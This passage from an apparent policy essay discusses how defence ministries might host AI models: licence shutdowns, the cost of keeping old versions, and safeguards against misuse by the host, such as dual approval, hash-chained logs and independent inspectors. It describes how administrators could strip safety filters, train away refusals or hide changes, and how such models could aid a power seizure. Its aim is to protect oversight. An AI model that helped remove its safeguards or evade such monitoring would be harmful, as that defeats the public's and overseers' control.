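A licence can also stop software from running on an air-gapped machine, because some commercial products check a licence key and shut down after its end date. A ministry that wants protection from withdrawal should insist on software without such a key, test the system with the clock set past the end of the contract, and secure the legal right to keep using it. Mensch has promised military customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation", which suggests that Mistral's licences contain few limits on use, though they could still limit the number of users or the duration.

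Governments that host a model on their own machines often still rely on the supplier's staff to maintain it. Under the civilian agreement in France, Mistral places engineers inside ministries to build the tools. Engineers who know the system can fix a fault in an hour that might take newcomers a week. If the supplier recalled them during a dispute, the model would keep running, but the service around it could slowly fail. One of them could also tamper with the system from inside. A ministry can reduce both risks by pairing each engineer with a member of its own staff and requiring written instructions for every repair.

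### The cost of an old version

Researchers often measure a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says this length of time has been doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

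If the length doubles every *d* months and a ministry keeps the same version for *t* months, the newest models can by then handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of four months, a version the ministry has held for six months is behind the newest models by a factor of about 2.8, and one held for a year is behind by a factor of 8. These factors are sensitive to the doubling time, and the AI evaluation organisation METR estimated it at 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

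| Doubling time | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.3 times behind | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 196 days | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

These figures are a rough guide. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent and warned in May that its tasks cannot reliably measure models beyond about 16 hours. The tasks mostly involve software, so progress in translation or naval planning may be slower. Usefulness is also not proportional to this measure. If a model that scores an eighth as high as a newer one already translates a maintenance manual well, the newer one may add very little.

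If a national supplier's best model were six months behind the leading American ones when the ministry installed it, and the ministry then kept it for another six months, it would end up a year behind. This is a drawback of France's choice of Mistral, though nobody has published a good estimate of how far behind Mistral is on military work.

But a ministry needs time to test. At a doubling time of four months, one month of testing puts it behind by a factor of 1.2, and three months by a factor of 1.7. In the first few weeks, testers can find common problems such as invented facts, frequent refusals or incompatibility with existing software. In later months they will probably find fewer faults, and they may never find a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. So the case for a short test of everything is fairly good, but the case for freezing a model for a year in the hope of making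 it safe is poor.

The right delay also depends on the job. An office assistant could move to a new version after two or three weeks, since a person will read the letter it drafts. A model that ranks targets should be tested for longer, because a mistake could kill people and an officer might have only seconds to notice it. A model that defends a network against hackers may need updating sooner, because the attackers may already be using the newest model. Hegseth's 30-day goal would suit the office assistant and perhaps network defence, but it seems too short for ranking targets. A ministry could also run the new version beside the old one for a few weeks and compare their answers before relying on the new one.

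France is trying to shorten the purchasing part of the delay. On 19 June 2026 its armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest", which allows exceptional purchasing procedures under EU law. She expected some purchases to take weeks instead of months, according to the Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). The ministry defines defence AI as AI built into systems for using or suppressing force, so the decision may not cover an office chatbot. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the arms procurement agency is also revising its contract clauses to force suppliers to use open architectures. Both changes should make it easier to bring in a new model, but the ministry would still have to test it.

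### Whoever commands the machines

The main objection to hosting is that it moves control to the people running the machines, who may be no more trustworthy than the supplier. An administrator could switch off the safety filter or add an instruction to the system prompt. With open weights, a small team could train away the model's refusals, which takes far less work than building a model. On an air-gapped network, no outsider would see any of this.

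Mistral's policy gives the host even more freedom. Mensch told AFP that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business" (*Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used*, 2026). He argued that the defence ministry has far more legitimacy than a company to make these decisions. Mistral would advise the armed forces on how reliable its tools are and let them decide how to deploy and use them.

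Emil Michael makes much the same argument about Anthropic, but his argument also covers only lawful orders. A model hosted on government machines will work as readily for a general or minister who is breaking the law as for anyone else with the same access.

One reply is that armies have always held dangerous equipment they can use without the manufacturer's permission, and few people think a rifle maker should be able to veto a coup. But a coup carried out with rifles depends on soldiers who are willing to fire them. If models took over work that soldiers and officials now do, a plotter who controlled the machines would need fewer willing people, which is the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

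For an ally of the United States, outside interference is the more immediate problem, because Washington has already cut foreign governments off from a model. Misuse by the host seems less likely in a stable democracy, but it would be much worse and might be impossible to reverse. Of the three grades, training its own model best protects a state from foreign suppliers, but it also gives officials the most ways to misuse the model, because they choose the training too. Hosting therefore makes sense for the most important military work only if somebody also monitors the host.

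### Safeguards against the host

A ministry could require two separate offices to approve every change to the weights, system prompt or safety filter. Each office would add a digital signature, and the machine would load only versions with both signatures. Britain has a similar rule for its most intrusive surveillance warrants, which a minister and then a judicial commissioner must approve. The rule works best when the offices answer to different people, because a minister in charge of both could obtain both signatures with one order.

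Approval can also become a formality. Mensch told the inquiry that people tend to think less as a machine does more of the work, and the same could happen to an official who has to approve a new version every month. It would help to send the official a short list of changes and the test results instead of a request for a signature.

A tamper-evident log records every change in a way that makes later editing visible. The software computes a fingerprint, a short string of characters, from each entry together with the fingerprint before it:

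fₙ = H(entryₙ, fₙ₋₁)

Here H is a function whose output changes completely if even one character of its input changes. Anyone who altered entry 500 would change its fingerprint and every fingerprint after it. An administrator with full access could recompute the whole chain to hide a change, so an outside office needs to receive the latest fingerprint regularly, perhaps every hour. Nobody could learn anything useful about the entries from the fingerprint, so it is reasonably safe to send out of a classified network.

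Nobody can tell from the log whether an entry was honest when someone wrote it. An administrator could also copy the weights to a machine without a log and misuse the model there. To catch this, somebody would have to know how many suitable machines the ministry owns and what each is doing.

Inspectors outside the chain of command could do that work. A parliament or an independent commission could appoint them and give them the right to visit without notice, read the logs and question staff in private. They could compare the stored weights with the fingerprint of the approved version, and the supplier could confirm which version it had delivered without being able to change the model. The inspectors would need security clearances and considerable technical skill, both of which are scarce. During a seizure of power the plotters might lock them out, but doing so would warn parliament and officers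 who had not joined the plot.

Inspectors also need a standard to check the model against. A published behaviour specification would set out what the model should do and which orders it should refuse, such as a request to plan the arrest of opposition legislators. Soldiers and judges would then know what counted as tampering. The ministry could keep operational details in a secret annex, as long as the annex could not override the public part and inspectors could read both. The refusals would have to be few and clear, because a model that mistook an ordinary arrest of enemy agents for a coup could endanger an operation. The model might not follow the published rules, so inspectors would have to run their own tests on every new version, including rushed ones.
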